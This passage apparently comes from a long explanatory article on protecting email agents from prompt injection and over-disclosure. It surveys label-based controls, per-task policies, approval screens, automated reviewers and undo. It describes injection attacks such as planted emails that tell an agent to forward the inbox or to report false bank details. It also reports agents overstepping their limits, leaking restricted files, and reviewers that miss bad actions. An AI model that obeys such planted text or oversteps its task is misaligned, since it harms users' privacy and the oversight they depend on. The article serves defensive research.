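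They tested two policies on AgentDojo with its built-in GPT-4o agent. FIDES's label policy blocks consequential actions once untrusted text is in the context. Their own policy checks whether the user asked for each action and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source, so it can allow a legitimate payment even after the agent has read a hostile message. In every setup below, the harness repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

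| Setup | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| With a filter that limits the available tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| With FIDES's label policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| With FORGE's own policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

(The last column leaves out attacks that the benchmark scored as successful although FORGE had blocked all the attacker's actions.)

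FORGE's own policy was about as secure as the label policy and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. This shows how much the choice of policy matters, but not that FORGE is twice as useful as FIDES, because the built-in agent lacked FIDES's hidden values. The average run took 7.7 seconds with FORGE's own policy and 5.9 seconds without FORGE.

GPT-4o is an old model, so these results overstate how easily a current agent falls for the attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that a recent model, even with no added defense, resisted every existing attack the researchers selected. They then generated new attacks, and 17.5% succeeded against the undefended agent. CaMeL cut this to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a model to filter out injected text, let 7.5% of attacks through, and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All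 the attack rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a set of about 40 cases, so PromptArmor may have let through just two more attacks than CaMeL.

Given those numbers, most people would probably choose the filter for everyday mail. CaMeL makes more sense where one leak would be very harmful. A filter's success rate can fall when attackers adapt to it, whereas CaMeL treats an address extracted from a hostile email as untrusted however the email is worded.

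### When labels spread until little is allowed

Labels that can only become stricter cause trouble in a long session. Suppose the agent opens two ordinary messages, one that only the user and the landlord may read and one that only the user and the dentist may read. Anything it writes afterwards counts as derived from both, so only the user may read it, and the agent can't answer either sender without an exception to the rule.

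Researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* to find out how much a better system design could help. The simulation, which used no language model, divided tasks of 20 tool calls among several agents, marked some calls as introducing sensitive data, and counted how many calls ended up with the sensitive label.

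With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending messages through a central coordinator raised the share of sensitive calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct connections. Using more agents reduced the spread because each one came across less of the sensitive data. However, the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents also helped.

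Even the ideal arrangement didn't stop the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a safe way to relax labels. Their measure counts calls that a policy might block, so it doesn't show how many tasks would fail. A policy that asks the user about these calls would prevent less work than one that denies them all.

A mail agent can avoid much of the problem by starting a new session for each message. Its reply to the landlord then depends only on the landlord's message and whatever else the agent needs to answer it. If the agent keeps notes in persistent memory, it would have to store their labels too, or a hostile instruction could lose its "untrusted" label between sessions.

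The APPA system (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) does something similar within one session. To inspect an untrusted message, the agent opens a temporary branch that starts with a copy of the session. The branch can read the message but can return only an answer in a fixed form, and APPA then discards the branch. The main session never receives the message, so the session's label doesn't change.

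APPA also gives the agent possible ways past a block, such as asking someone to approve that one email or running a program that removes the private details. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that an agent can never clear a block caused by a label by reading more data. In their tests, task completion with APPA ranged from 64.2% to 91%, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

In one APPA example, a single tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A harness that checks only the labels from before the call would let the email go out, because the agent hasn't read anything secret yet. APPA works out what the label would be after the read and blocks the call before it starts.

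Another way to limit label creep is to estimate which inputs affected an output and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels from one small agent this way, but wrongly dropped a necessary label in 3.9% of runs. That trade-off could be good for office work, but the method replaces a fixed rule with a statistical estimate.

### False summaries

A hostile email can do harm without triggering any tool call. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the email instructs the reading model to produce an empty summary. The plan runs correctly and every label is correct, but the user never learns what was in the other messages.

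A forged message could similarly make the reading model report that the landlord's bank details have changed. The user then pays the wrong account themselves, even though the mail agent has sent nothing. In the FORGE tests, every attack that still succeeded involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check. Costa and colleagues didn't count attacks that only altered text as successes.

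Labels can still help if the harness shows them to the user. A note that a claim comes from an unknown sender would make the false bank details easier to spot. Having the reading model handle each message separately also helps, because the stranger's email can then corrupt its own summary but not the summary of the landlord's email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists deciding which parts of a context need their own labels as an unsolved problem, because a model can blend several sources into one sentence.

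Policies can require that a message's contents, as well as its recipient, come from trusted input. That would stop the agent from sending a corrupted summary, but it would also stop it from sending an accurate summary of a stranger's email.

### Early deployments

These designs have been slow to reach the products people use. In May 2026 Sophos, a security company, wrote that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the two-model split. Later that month Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES as an experimental feature that developers have to turn on. Once on, its default settings hide untrusted results from the main model and use a reading model without tools.

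Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental support in Copilot CLI, a coding agent, but this support doesn't yet cover all of the agent's tools. Microsoft's published sample policy for chat messages is looser than the two conditions above. It allows a message if the request came from a trusted context or if everyone in the channel is already allowed to read the contents, and otherwise leaves the decision to the user.

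Google's Chrome browser agent uses a separate model, partly inspired by CaMeL and the two-model split, to check whether each proposed action matches the user's goal. According to Google Cloud, this model receives only a description of the action, which gives a hostile web page little chance to influence it. But the model can still misjudge an action, so the check is a probabilistic control rather than an enforced boundary.

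Developers can also give the reading model some tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system in which a model that has read untrusted text may still call a tool if the labels permit it. For example, a reading model could look up a sender in the address book without being able to send anything.

The current version of FIDES in Agent Framework treats a tool's results as trusted and public unless someone labels the tool. A developer who connects a second mailbox and forgets the label would therefore let strangers' messages pass as trusted instructions. Microsoft acknowledges the problem and has asked developers whether unlabeled results should count as untrusted instead.

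Correct labels also need a sensible policy. Willison quotes the CaMeL researchers acknowledging that users have to write and maintain these policies, and adds that after two decades in application security he still finds them hard to think through. For the user's mailbox, someone has to specify that the accountant may read the whole tax return but the landlord may learn only one number from it.

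## Who decides what a particular task requires?

Least privilege gives a program only the access its task needs, so someone first has to state what the task is. The instruction "Deal with my mail" doesn't specify it. Suppose a user gives an agent this instruction when two people have asked for the user's latest tax return. One is the user's accountant, who needs it to prepare this year's filing, and the other is a stranger. The agent would carry out either request the same way, by finding the return, attaching it to a reply and sending it.

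A fixed rule works badly here. Forbidding all attachments from the tax folder would keep the return from the accountant, while allowing them for anyone who asks would let the stranger get it too. The user could add an exception for the accountant's address, but after a change of accountant, the rule would still allow tax documents to go to the old one and not the new one.

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tested two fixed policies on an agent with 20 file and email tasks, such as backing up important files by email. Under a policy that blocked every change, the agent completed none of the tasks, because each involved writing something. Under a policy that allowed everything except deletion, it completed 12.2 on average. But the second policy wouldn't have stopped it from obeying a planted email that told it to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Forwarding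 them was right if the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, but not if the user had asked it to sort the mail.

### What makes a disclosure proper

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004, helps explain how the accountant's request differs from the stranger's. According to the theory, whether it is proper to share information depends on the norms of the setting, not simply on whether the information is private or public. In particular, it depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which the sender shares it.

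| | Accountant's request | Stranger's request | Landlord's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user, through the agent | The user, through the agent | The user, through the agent |
| Recipient | The user's current accountant | Someone the user doesn't know | The user's landlord |
| Subject | The user and spouse | The user and spouse | The user |
| Kind of information | The whole tax return | The whole tax return | One income figure |
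| Terms | In confidence, to prepare this year's filing | None | To check that the user can pay the rent |
| Proper? | Yes | No | Yes |

Changing one detail of a request can change whether the information should be shared. If the accountant wanted the same tax return as a sample for a training course, the user would probably refuse, even though only the terms of sharing had changed. Similarly, the spouse's earnings belong in a joint tax filing but not in a letter to the landlord.

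A policy checker can read the recipient's address and the file's name from a tool call, but it usually can't tell whom the file is about or why the recipient wants it. It also can't tell from an address whether someone is still the user's accountant. Contextual integrity identifies the facts that matter, but someone still has to supply them.

### When the agent lacks the facts

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, studied violations that occur when an agent lacks the information to recognize them. In one case, a user asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer, David Liu. The folder holds a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The sheet contains pay guidance restricted to managers and human resources staff, who had put it there temporarily. Nothing in the agent's context window shows that the guidance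 is restricted, so the agent shares all three files. Nobody has attacked the agent, and the user is allowed to share files.

Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, wrote 60 risky cases like this and 60 safe ones for comparison. They tested five models and reviewed every run by hand. The models broke the organization's policy in 286 of 300 risky runs (95.3%). The agents had instructions to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised that figure.

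Adding the organization's general rules to the prompt cut violations to 122 of 300 (40.7%), though the prompt still didn't say which files were restricted or which contacts had left. Violation rates ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. General rules can make a model more cautious, but it can't learn from them that the reference sheet is confidential. The published results for the safe cases count only violations, so they don't show how often the more cautious models refused legitimate work.

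Wu and Gong also built a checker called Sentinel, which has access to the organization's records of people, documents and projects. When an agent tries to send something, Sentinel adds the proposed transfer to a temporary copy of those records and tests the result against seven conditions. It then allows the action, blocks it or requests clarification.

Like a system that uses information-flow labels, Sentinel tracks what the agent has read. If the agent has opened a confidential quarterly report, for example, Sentinel blocks a later email to a partner company.

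Sentinel was tested on recordings of the original runs. It caught 267 of 304 violations, raised five false alarms and was right 93.0% of the time. It asked for clarification in ten of the 37 violations it missed, but Wu and Gong didn't count that as a catch. A simple filter that checked only visible text, such as dollar amounts and the word "salary", caught about 40% of violations.

These conditions favored Sentinel because its designers also wrote the test cases and its records contained every fact it needed. In a separate simulation, Sentinel caught every violation when its records were complete, but only 52% on average after Wu and Gong deleted a random half of the people and documents from its records.

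A company at least has a staff directory and a document system to build such records from, but most people have only an address book, which probably won't show, for example, that they stopped using an accountant in March.

### Checking the wording of an outgoing email

Even with complete records, Sentinel would struggle to give the landlord only one figure from the return, because it mainly tracks which documents an email draws on. Other systems check the text of the email. Typically, a second model reads each draft, and if it finds a privacy problem, the agent's main model tries again. This can take a lot of computation, especially when someone keeps pressing for exact figures or original records.

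*Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (Cai, Huang and Hou, 2026) adds a rewriting step before that check. The harness intercepts the draft and uses it and the user's instruction to create an "information-release contract", a structured description of what the email must keep, what it should make more general and what it must not add.

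Gemma, a model small enough to run on local hardware, then rewrites the draft to fit the description. The checking model reads the result, and if it rejects the email, Gemma can revise it again. The harness sends only the exact text that passed, or blocks the email if no version passes within three rounds.

Cai and colleagues tested this on 149 email tasks, each in an ordinary version and a version with added pressure to reveal private details. They compared it with the usual check-and-repair method and with Gemma's rewriting alone.

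| | Check and repair | Local rewrite only | Local rewrite, then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a leak, ordinary | 11.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Tasks with a leak, under pressure | 28.2% | 21.5% | 18.8% |
| Usable emails, ordinary | 85.2% | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Tokens processed by remote models, ordinary | 8.7 million | 5.4 million | 7.2 million |
| Tokens processed by remote models, under pressure | 11.5 million | 5.3 million | 7.3 million |

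The full method leaked less than check and repair. It also used fewer remote tokens, mainly because the main model no longer had to repair its own drafts, but Gemma processed another 1.1 to 1.2 million tokens locally. Under pressure, the full method still leaked something in nearly one in five tasks.

The improved figure for usable emails includes emails that only partly did what the user asked. The share that fully satisfied the request fell slightly, from 43.0% with check and repair to 39.6% with the full method. Making details more general protects privacy, but it doesn't help a landlord who needs an exact figure. Models judged both the leaks and the usefulness, and the model that looked for leaks came from the same family as the checker.

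In one case, Gemma's rewrite of an email about a pupil's health removed the name of the condition but still mentioned respiratory care and environmental triggers. A reader could have worked out two of the three private facts. With the final check in place, the email referred only to a general care plan.

The information-release contract contributed a good deal to the result. In a separate test on the same drafts, Gemma's rewrites under pressure leaked in 32.2% of tasks with only a general instruction to protect privacy, and in 14.8% with the contract. But software has to infer the contract from the instruction and the draft, and it can be wrong about what the recipient needs.

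### A policy for each request

Tsai and Bagdasarian's own system, Conseca, has a model decide what a task requires before the agent starts work. If the user asks the agent to send the accountant the latest tax return, it would work like this:

1. A policy-writing model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and information that the developer has chosen to trust, such as the user's address book and folder names. It doesn't receive the text of any email.
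2. The model writes a policy saying which tools the agent may use, with what inputs, and why. Here it might allow the agent to open files in the tax folder and send email only to the accountant's saved address. It might forbid deletion because the task doesn't require it.
3. The agent starts work, and ordinary code compares each tool call with the policy. If the code refuses a call, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

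The policy is already fixed when the agent reads the stranger's message. The message may still mislead the agent, but the code will block any attempt to send the return to the stranger's address. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, an agent protected by Conseca can read the mail and change its plan within the policy's limits.

The agent completed an average of 12.0 of the 20 tasks with Conseca and 14.0 without any policy. Conseca blocked the agent from forwarding the vulnerability emails except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This was an early test with a small set of invented tasks and an old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

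One of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples shows how a policy can fail even when code enforces it exactly. The user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The generated policy allows the agent to send email from Alice to work addresses if the subject line contains the word "urgent". This would block a reply titled "Re: Server down", however urgent the problem was. It would also let the agent email Alice's tax return to any colleague, as long as the subject line said "urgent".

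### When the task changes along the way

A request like "do whatever my landlord asks in today's email" is as hard for Conseca as for CaMeL, because the policy-writing model doesn't see the email either. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that the system may have to change its policy in response to outside text, but doing so gives that text some influence over the policy.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model update the policy as the agent works, but treat an update differently if it would allow something new. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows. The system automatically accepts a new policy P′ only if

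A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that every call allowed by the new policy was already allowed by the old one. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together, searches for a call that only the new policy would allow. If it finds one, the update needs approval.

In their example, the user asks the agent to follow a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy lets the agent search only for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post messages. This change requires approval. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that recipient, and the limit takes effect automatically. The agent then reads another email, which contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this misleads the model into proposing permission to forward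 the mail, the solver detects that the change would expand the policy, and the agent can't use the permission without approval.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FIDES and FORGE, attacks on an unprotected GPT-4o agent succeeded 39.9% of the time. The first policy cut this to 2.5%. Updates to the policy cut it further, to 1.0%, even though the test setup approved every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, and the rest narrowed the policy or left it unchanged. When a person reviewed the policies and expansions, no attacks succeeded.

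The solver shows whether an update would allow something new, but not whether the user would want it. A landlord's request for proof of income and a stranger's request for a tax return might both require permission to open the tax folder and send an email. Someone still has to judge which request is legitimate, and the user is the obvious person to ask. Progent also doesn't prevent an agent from doing harm with the permissions its task needs, such as giving the landlord too much detail in an email it is allowed to send.

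### How often models get the policy wrong

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested how well Claude Haiku 4.5 chose permissions for 100 invented office tasks. The model granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks and withheld a necessary one in 11%. A stronger model would probably do better, but an unnecessary permission gives an attacker something to use, and a missing one can stop the work.

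Models can also misread clear instructions when turning them into rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a policy in which "the assigned nurse" became any nurse. Similarly, "my accountant" could become anyone at the accounting firm. When asked to write rules that prohibited something, a model working in a single pass got 62.5% of them wrong. It often left out the specific prohibition and relied on a general default of refusing requests. Such a policy can look correct to someone who checks only that the code runs.

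*MetaPermit* (2026) notes that a model can write different policies for tasks with similar meanings, so a small change in the user's wording might change what the agent is allowed to do.

Formal checks can catch some mistakes. In *ActGov* (2026), a model proposes policies, and a solver must confirm that they preserve certain security requirements before the system uses them. As with FORGE, the check doesn't help with a requirement that people forgot to include.

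Generated policies can do much worse when an attacker already controls the agent. In *Pincer*, Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) adapted Conseca to control file access and tested it with two invented users, a software developer and a lawyer. When the compromised agent requested files it shouldn't have, the Conseca-style policy granted access 63.5% of the time for the developer and 16.0% for the lawyer.

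A model that decides which files an agent needs can be misled by file names, among other things. For example, an attacker could put a file called "taxreturn2025-corrected.txt" in a project folder that the user shares with others. When the user asks the agent to "Summarize my tax documents", the model may take the file for a misplaced tax return and grant access.

Pincer tries to learn from the user's habits. A separate model is given the user's past requests and approvals, and a record of which files earlier tasks used. For its main decision, software replaces the names of files and folders with random codes. The codes still show whether a requested file is in a folder that similar tasks have used, but a misleading name can't affect this decision. Two further decisions take into account the file's contents and a policy drafted at the start of the task. The agent gets access only if all three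 decisions are in favor.

Pincer granted 28.4% of the forbidden requests for the developer and 8.1% for the lawyer. It also granted slightly fewer legitimate requests than the Conseca-style policy, 89.7% against 91.3% for the developer and 90.9% against 98.1% for the lawyer. It used two to three times as many tokens as the other protected systems. The approach suits repeated work, such as sending documents to the same accountant every year, but it has much less information to use when a user first makes a request involving a new accountant.

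Users can also set fixed rules and let a model write policies within them. Progent supports this by applying the fixed rules first, so a generated policy can't allow anything those rules forbid. For example, a user might forbid the agent from sending anything in the tax folder to people outside the address book. That rule would protect a tax return even if the model wrote a policy that allowed sending it to a stranger.

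## Do user approval, automated review and undo close the gap?

Rules and policies can't settle some decisions, such as whether a new accountant should receive a tax return. Only the user can make these, so most products have the agent stop and ask. Asking can work in two ways that look identical on the screen.

Sometimes the request for approval comes from the model itself, which has been trained or instructed to ask. OpenAI trained the ChatGPT agent it launched in July 2025 to ask before taking actions with outside effects, such as sending an email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model asked in 91.0% of relevant test cases, and in 99.9% of those involving high-stakes messages. OpenAI considers the first figure an underestimate because of flaws in the test. If the model doesn't ask, nothing stops the email, so this kind of confirmation has the same weakness as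 a written rule.

The harness can block a send call until the user clicks a button to approve it. This is an enforced boundary as long as the agent can't click the button itself. But it guarantees only that someone clicked, which gives little protection if the user couldn't tell what they were approving.

### What an approval screen has to show

Suppose the agent has mistaken a stranger for the user's accountant. A card that reads "Send your accountant the documents they asked for?" won't reveal the mistake, because the model wrote the summary and the summary repeats it. The user needs to see something more like this:

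```
SEND EMAIL
To:            office@new-accounts.example   (not in your address book)
Cc, Bcc:       none
Attachment:    Tax return 2025.pdf   (from your "Tax" folder)
Text:          [the whole message]
Requested by:  an email that arrived today at 8:12
               (first message from this sender)
```

The harness can copy the recipient, text and attachment from the tool call, and can itself check the address book and the folder. The last entry is harder, because the harness has to track which message prompted the action, much as FIDES tracks where data came from. The harness also has to send exactly what the user saw and ask again if the model changes anything.

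OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly recommends showing reviewers an action's effect, the resource it affects and its destination, not just the name of a familiar service. It also points out that approving or refusing a send doesn't undo the reading that came before it. By the time the user rejects this email, the return is already in the context window and probably in the provider's logs.

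Even a complete screen won't keep the medical deduction from the landlord if the user only skims the text.

### What Claude and ChatGPT ask

In September 2026, Claude asked the user by default before sending, replying to or forwarding a Gmail message, and Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* advised readers to keep that setting. The default has since changed for many users. An October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

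In auto mode, an automated check replaces most approval prompts. Claude can send email without asking unless the check flags the action or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* warns that the check "can miss risky actions". Users who want to approve each email can choose Manual mode or, where it is available, set the send tool to "Always ask".

ChatGPT has up to four settings for a connected app, which OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes:

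- "Always ask" prompts the user before reading anything or making changes.
- "Allow read actions" prompts only before changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets those through, while riskier ones may need approval or fail outright.
- "Allow all actions" removes the prompts, and OpenAI labels it as carrying elevated risk.

When ChatGPT asks for approval, users of some personal accounts see an "Always allow" button beside "Allow once". One hurried click can end the prompts for a group of future actions, although OpenAI doesn't offer the button for actions that need extra safety review. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that employees build for their company's workspace need a person's approval before making changes by default, but the employee who builds an agent can change that default.

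### Agents that work while nobody is watching

Approval is harder to arrange for an agent that runs all day. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, works through the user's connected apps and can follow up by email or text message.

A dot may look through connected sources before the user has asked for anything. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes OpenAI as saying that the tools for this research can't send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser. The user's settings can't loosen the restriction. This enforced boundary is sensible for work that nobody requested, but the dot can still save private notes about what it reads. Disconnecting an app doesn't erase them, and users can't view or edit individual notes, so they have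 to reset the dot to remove one.

For work the user has assigned, custom rules sort a dot's actions into those it may take alone, those that need approval and those it may not take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). How far a user can rely on these rules depends on whether the harness enforces them or the model only reads them. OpenAI also wrote a confirmation policy for dots, and the dots' harness gives it higher priority than Codex's harness gives Codex's policy.

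In an appendix to Astra's system card, OpenAI describes sending dots 50,000 simulated emails in 100 runs. About a third were attacks, and none succeeded. With no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% of such runs, but each run contained 166 attacks, far more than most people would receive in that much mail. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It says some known vulnerabilities remain, but that exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

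Longer runs of ordinary work caused more problems. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits often changed without the user saying so, and the dots had to infer the new limits from business records and earlier decisions. They overstepped in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of these cases was severe, and typically the dots carried information from one task into an unrelated one. But a confirmation policy would do little to prevent this, because a dot that has misjudged a task's limits has no reason to ask for approval.

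### How carefully people check

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

A controlled study provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how long testers spent on each prompt.

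At the testers' level of attention, adding a human reviewer to the automated check in auto mode barely helped. The check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%).

People might do better with their own mail. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and a stranger's name may be easier to notice than a dangerous line of code. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, the testers were professionals and the commands weren't subtle, so it isn't safe to assume that someone approving a dozen emails in a row reads each one closely.

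Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Similarly, a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had approved in advance every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

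Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans are probably wrong more often, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a revision. Still, people seem to engage with questions that are rare and concern something they care about. An email agent designed this way would read mail and save drafts without asking, and would prompt the user only about the few actions that a policy checker holds for approval.

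### Review by a second model

An automated reviewer is a second model that judges a proposed action before the harness carries it out. It doesn't get bored, and it can help even if the same company made both models. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle. The reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should go ahead.

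Limiting what an automated reviewer sees can make it harder to mislead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. This keeps the reviewer from adopting the agent's reasons for a bad action and from reading hostile text in a web page or email. In one case, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the reviewer blocked it.

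The restriction often prevents the reviewer from determining where a detail came from. If the agent proposes sending the tax return to a certain address, the reviewer may be unable to determine whether that address came from the user's contacts or from a stranger's email. A policy checker with access to the address book could make that distinction.

Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first one flagged.

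| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overstepping missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more bad actions through. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A reviewer could likewise mistake last week's approval to send the return to an accountant for permission to send it to everyone copied on the accountant's reply.

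False alarms can outnumber real catches even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions oversteps. Out of 100,000 actions, this reviewer would catch about 83 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly block about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six blocks would be mistakes. A mistaken block is usually a minor problem, because the agent can find another way to do the job without bothering the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness returns the decision to a person.

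OpenAI's automated reviewer works similarly. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside its sandbox. The reviewer checks the other 720, rejects seven and leaves three for the user. In simulated cases where an overeager agent went too far, the reviewer caught 90.3%.

A second model will share some of the first one's mistakes. If an agent oversteps once in 100 tasks and its reviewer misses one in ten of those cases, one task in 1,000 goes wrong, but only if the two fail independently. Models trained on much the same text may misread a vague instruction in the same way or lack the same fact. A reviewer with no access to the company's records couldn't have known that the pay guidance in Wu and Gong's onboarding folder was confidential.

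In OpenAI's testing, a reviewer for dots performed slightly less well when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action. Users can help by giving clearer instructions. OpenAI advises against prompts like "Check my email and handle everything", which leave a reviewer very little to compare an action with.

Automated review is a clear improvement for anyone who would otherwise approve every prompt without reading it, but it is still a probabilistic control. Trębacz and colleagues say it shouldn't be treated as a guarantee of security, and OpenAI's guide for businesses says advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. A user can combine review with fixed prohibitions. For example, Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that a Claude Code rule denying a tool applies in every mode, even the one that skips approvals.

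### What undo can repair

Some mistakes matter less if the user can reverse them, so a harness can offer the agent only the recoverable form of an action.

| Action | Recoverable form | What the user may still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a message | Move it to the trash | A deadline that passed while the message was hidden |
| Change a file | Keep the earlier version | Work that somebody based on the wrong version |
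| Send an email | Save a draft, or hold the email for ten minutes | Everything in it, once it has gone |
| Share a file | Ask first, or set an expiry date | Whatever the recipient read or copied |

Claude can archive Gmail messages or move them to the trash but can't delete them permanently, as Engadget notes. Mail filters are harder to undo from within Claude. Anthropic's *Gmail* lists a tool for creating filters but none for deleting them, so the user would have to find and remove an unwanted filter in Gmail. Until then, it would keep acting on new messages, even after the session ends.

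The recoverable copy has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because the same token could delete both. The trash protects a message only until the mail service empties it, so a user who doesn't notice the loss for months may be unable to restore the message.

A limit on bulk operations gives the user time to notice. If the harness had allowed 20 deletions an hour, Summer Yue would have lost 20 messages instead of hundreds before she reached her computer. The harness has to keep the count itself, because a model can lose track of how many messages it has deleted.

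Holding outgoing mail for ten minutes works only if someone checks it during that time. Drafts are safer because they wait for the user, who could go through a dozen of them in one sitting.

Undo works for a deletion because the account keeps a copy of the message that the user can restore. But a disclosure gives someone else a copy. Withdrawing access to a shared file stops the recipient from opening it again, but doesn't remove a copy they have already downloaded. The user can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but can't do the same for a leaked medical history.

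### Stopping an agent

A message telling the agent to stop is another written rule, so it works only if the model follows it. In a related test, Dots adapted correctly in all 17 cases where someone explicitly changed a permission partway through a task. But a stop control should work even if the model doesn't follow instructions. It should end the program that runs the agent's loop, and the user should be able to reach it from a phone.

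OpenAI's 2025 agent had a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites, such as mail accounts. When the agent was using its browser on one, Watch Mode automatically paused it as soon as the user became inactive or left the conversation. This suits an agent that the user is sitting beside, but it would defeat the purpose of a dot, which is meant to work while the user is away.

Stopping the program doesn't cancel its access. OpenAI's guide treats the two as separate operations, because a token that another service has already received may still work after the task ends, and revoking a token doesn't necessarily stop work in progress. Changing an app's permission setting in ChatGPT doesn't disconnect the account either.

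After a serious failure, the user should stop the agent first, then disconnect it in the mail account's own security settings. Scheduled tasks and any emails still on hold need canceling separately. Emails already delivered will stay in the recipient's inbox.
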